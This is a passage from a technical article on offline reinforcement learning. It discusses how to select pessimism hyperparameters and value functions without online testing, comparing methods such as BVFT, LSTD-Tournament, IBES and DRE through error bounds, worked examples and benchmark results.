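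ATAC's improvement guarantee holds for every β, so Cheng and colleagues suggest tuning β online, starting at zero and raising it gradually. In a hospital, testing each β would still be a clinical trial. If 70% of patients recover under current practice, detecting a drop to 65% would take about 530 patients for each β (with a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power). The guarantee also does not cover the neural algorithm, which does not solve the game exactly.

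*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most offline papers choose their settings by testing policies in the simulator. It gives the example of CQL, whose developers started from algorithms already tuned online and then chose the step size by the learned policy's online return. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues varied only two settings of CQL, the length of training and the strength of its pessimism, and obtained 90 policies, all of which would have to be run to find the best one by testing.

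The choice matters because, in four sets of such policies for Atari games, a policy picked at random fell short of the best by 40% to 70% of the gap between the best and the worst.

### Why held-out loss cannot make the choice

Training with several settings and keeping the one with the lowest held-out loss, as in supervised learning, is unreliable here. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the held-out one-step loss equals the squared residual plus the variance of the target. Holding out data removes overfitting but not this variance. In the three-state example, the flat guess would still have a lower loss than the true values, however large the held-out set is.

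Even a perfect estimate of the squared residual would not be enough to choose β. For a given policy, raising β can only lower the residual of the adversary's best reply. Picking the β with the smallest residual would therefore always give the largest β, and so the least pessimism.

We need to compare the policies' returns instead. We can train a policy for each β, estimate its return with a separate method such as fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), and pick the β with the highest estimate. But we then also have to choose a network size, learning rate and training time for FQE. When Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used FQE to rank their CQL policies, the rank correlation between the estimated and true returns was 0.12 in one game and 0.02 in another.

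They also prove that choosing between policies is, in the worst case, as hard as evaluating them. A method that reliably picks the better of two policies could be used to evaluate a policy π by adding a new first state, where one action ends the process with a known reward r and the other starts the original problem, in which π is followed. The method's choice between these actions shows whether the return of π is above or below r. If returns lie between 0 and 100, seven such choices with suitable values of r locate the return to within 1. Lower bounds for evaluation therefore apply to selection. With A actions and H steps, the number of episodes needed can grow like A^(H−1), which is about 390,000 for 25 actions and five steps. A practical selection method has to rely on extra assumptions about the data or the candidates.

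### Comparing value functions in pairs

Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, construct the helper class from the candidates themselves. Their method, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), takes a dataset, a list of candidate value functions and a rounding width. It was designed to find Q⋆, and Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to the value function of a given policy. For each candidate f and each opponent f′, the adapted method does the following:

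1. Round the outputs of both functions, and group together all state-action pairs on which f has the same rounded value and f′ does too.
2. Average the one-step targets of f within each group. These averages serve as the helper function.
3. Compute the root-mean-square distance between f and the averages.

The score of f is its largest distance against any opponent, and the candidate with the lowest score is selected. In the three-state example, when the flat guess is its own opponent, u and v fall into one group with an average target of 5, and the distance is zero. When the true values are the opponent, u and v fall into separate groups with averages of 10 and 0, and the mean squared distance is 5. The true values have a distance of zero against both opponents.

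The method does not need completeness because averaging within groups never increases the largest difference between two functions. Applying the Bellman operator and then averaging therefore still shrinks this difference by a factor of γ, so if one of the two candidates is correct, it is the only function that the two steps together leave unchanged.

BVFT avoids the lower bound of Foster and colleagues by assuming the stronger form of coverage that their construction violates. This assumption also requires every action to have at least a fixed positive probability in every state, so it fails if there is even one treatment that clinicians never give in some state.

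The guarantee is also weak because its error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. With γ = 0.9, a coverage coefficient of 50 and ten candidates, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 V_max takes about 10^12 tuples, ignoring constant factors.

Zhang and Jiang choose the rounding width from the data by taking the width with the lowest score. With no rounding and no repeated values, every record is its own group and the score reduces to the naive loss. Coarser groups lower the score by averaging out noise, until they start to mix pairs with different values and the score rises again.

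On five Atari games, Zhang and Jiang ranked policies about as well with BVFT and 50,000 transitions as with FQE and a million. On three simulated robots with continuous actions, BVFT did not consistently beat a random ranking, because the value functions from training were poor estimates of Q^π. ATAC's value functions would have the same problem, since they are low by design. To address this, Zhang and Jiang fit several versions of FQE to each policy and used BVFT to choose among them. This did about as well as the best single version of FQE, or better.

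In later tests, however, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that BVFT often performed like the naive loss, probably because its groups were too small to average out any noise.

### Candidates as test functions

LSTD-Tournament, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, proposed, requires no rounding. It scores a candidate f_i by

max over k of | E_n[ f_k(s, a) · (f_i(s, a) − r − γ f_i(s′, π)) ] |,

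which is the largest average residual with the candidates as test functions. To derive it, they treat two candidates as the features of a linear class. If one of them is Q^π, the class is realizable, and least-squares temporal difference learning can identify it. In the three-state example, the flat guess scores 5 when the true values serve as the test function, while the true values score 0.

If Q^π is among the m candidates, the error in the return is at most

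24 V_max³ / σ · √( log(8m/δ) / n ),

where σ measures how well the data can tell Q^π apart from each other candidate. It is the smallest singular value of the matrices in the pairwise regressions. With γ = 0.99, 15 candidates, δ = 0.05 and a σ as large as V_max², an error of 1 out of 100 takes about 45 million tuples.

If σ is zero, there is no guarantee, and wrong candidates can score zero, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example at γ = 5/6.

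Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot with 3,200 transitions. They made 15 copies of the simulator with different gravity and another 15 with different noise, then computed the target policy's values in each copy by running the policy in it. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector, even more reliable than methods that used the simulators themselves. However, the candidates in the main experiments always included the correct value function. When they removed it and used increasingly inaccurate copies, the errors of all methods grew.

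Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences f_i − f_j between candidates as test functions and subtract a penalty for large differences. If f_j is close to Q^π, then f_i − f_j is close to the error of f_i, which makes it a good test function. Their guarantee holds even if no candidate is exactly right, but it requires a condition on the data that can fail when the behaviour policy differs from π. A second version avoids that condition by weighting the data by estimated density ratios.

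The table shows the average error in estimated return on Liu, Zhao and colleagues' hopper benchmark and on four D4RL robots. The D4RL errors are fractions of the difference between the best and worst policies' returns.

| Selector | Hopper, main | Hopper, poor coverage | D4RL robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
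| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Naive one-step loss | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

All three alternatives clearly beat the naive loss. But on the D4RL robot tasks, even the best selector's estimate of the return was off by nearly 60% of the range. Part of this error probably comes from the 60 FQE candidates, since no selector can do better than the best candidate. Errors shared by all policies would also cancel in a ranking. Even so, estimates this poor could not tell apart two policies trained with neighbouring values of β.

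### Estimating the residual with a tuned helper

Held-out loss is a valid criterion for choosing a helper network that estimates the Bellman residual of a fixed value function f, though not for choosing f itself. Fixing f also fixes its one-step targets, so fitting the helper is an ordinary regression. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues use this in Identifiable BE Selection (IBES). For each candidate f, they fit networks of several sizes to the one-step errors, keep the network with the lowest held-out loss, and insert it into the dual form of the squared residual. They then select the candidate with the smallest estimated squared residual.

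IBES needed less data than BVFT on two small control problems and their randomised versions. On Atari, neither IBES, FQE, nor a combination of the two consistently beat random selection.

A value function can have a small residual and still lead to a bad policy. In one Atari set, IBES tended to select networks with little training, whose values, and hence residuals, were still small. Conversely, 100·Q⋆ has a large residual, but its greedy policy is optimal.

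*Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Miyaguchi, 2026) presents the Duality-based Residual Estimator (DRE), which also estimates the residual without a model of the environment. DRE searches for the test function w that maximizes the average residual weighted by w, divided by the size of w. With unlimited data and all functions allowed, this maximum is the root-mean-square residual. The denominator is never less than 1, which keeps the variance finite without adding bias. DRE finds w by regression and uses the data to choose the regression's settings.

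The error bound for the selected candidate includes the smallest residual on the list times a coverage coefficient, the error of the best available setting for w, and a sampling term of order n^(−1/2). The user doesn't need to know which setting is best. The evidence so far is a proof of concept on FrozenLake, a small grid game, where Miyaguchi found that the estimator tracked the best candidate for three target policies.

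### How much of the gap remains

Selecting among policies trained with different values of β greatly reduces the number of functions the bounds must cover. With ten values of β and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bounds is about 5, compared with 2.2 million for the network. But the guarantee is then only relative to the other nine policies, and it requires accurate estimates for all ten.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also brings back the problem that pessimism was meant to solve. The policies trained with the largest β are the most likely to leave the data, so their estimates are the least reliable, and one of them can be chosen because its value is overestimated. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that when FQE chose badly in the control problems, it had often greatly overestimated one policy. A pessimistic selector would help, but it would need its own threshold. Zhang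 and Jiang leave a pessimistic BVFT as an open problem, partly because BVFT's groups change with each pair it compares, so a state may count as covered in one comparison but not in another.

Residual estimates could help to set ε more directly. One could train a value network only to minimise the residual, estimate its residual on held-out data with a tuned helper, and set ε somewhat above that estimate. This would make an empty version space unlikely, but it would not ensure that accurate value functions satisfy the constraint. On the noisiest humanoid data of Fujimoto and colleagues, FQE was much more accurate than direct minimisation, but its squared residual was 484, compared with 0.07 for direct minimisation. A threshold of 0.14, twice the minimum, would therefore exclude the FQE function while admitting the less accurate one.

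An FQE fit also gives a rough estimate of the mean squared advantage. If the constraint's threshold is above this estimate, relative pessimism can stop favouring a policy over the recorded actions. If the smallest residual the network can reach is higher than the estimate, no threshold is useful for this network and dataset, and copying the behaviour policy is safer.
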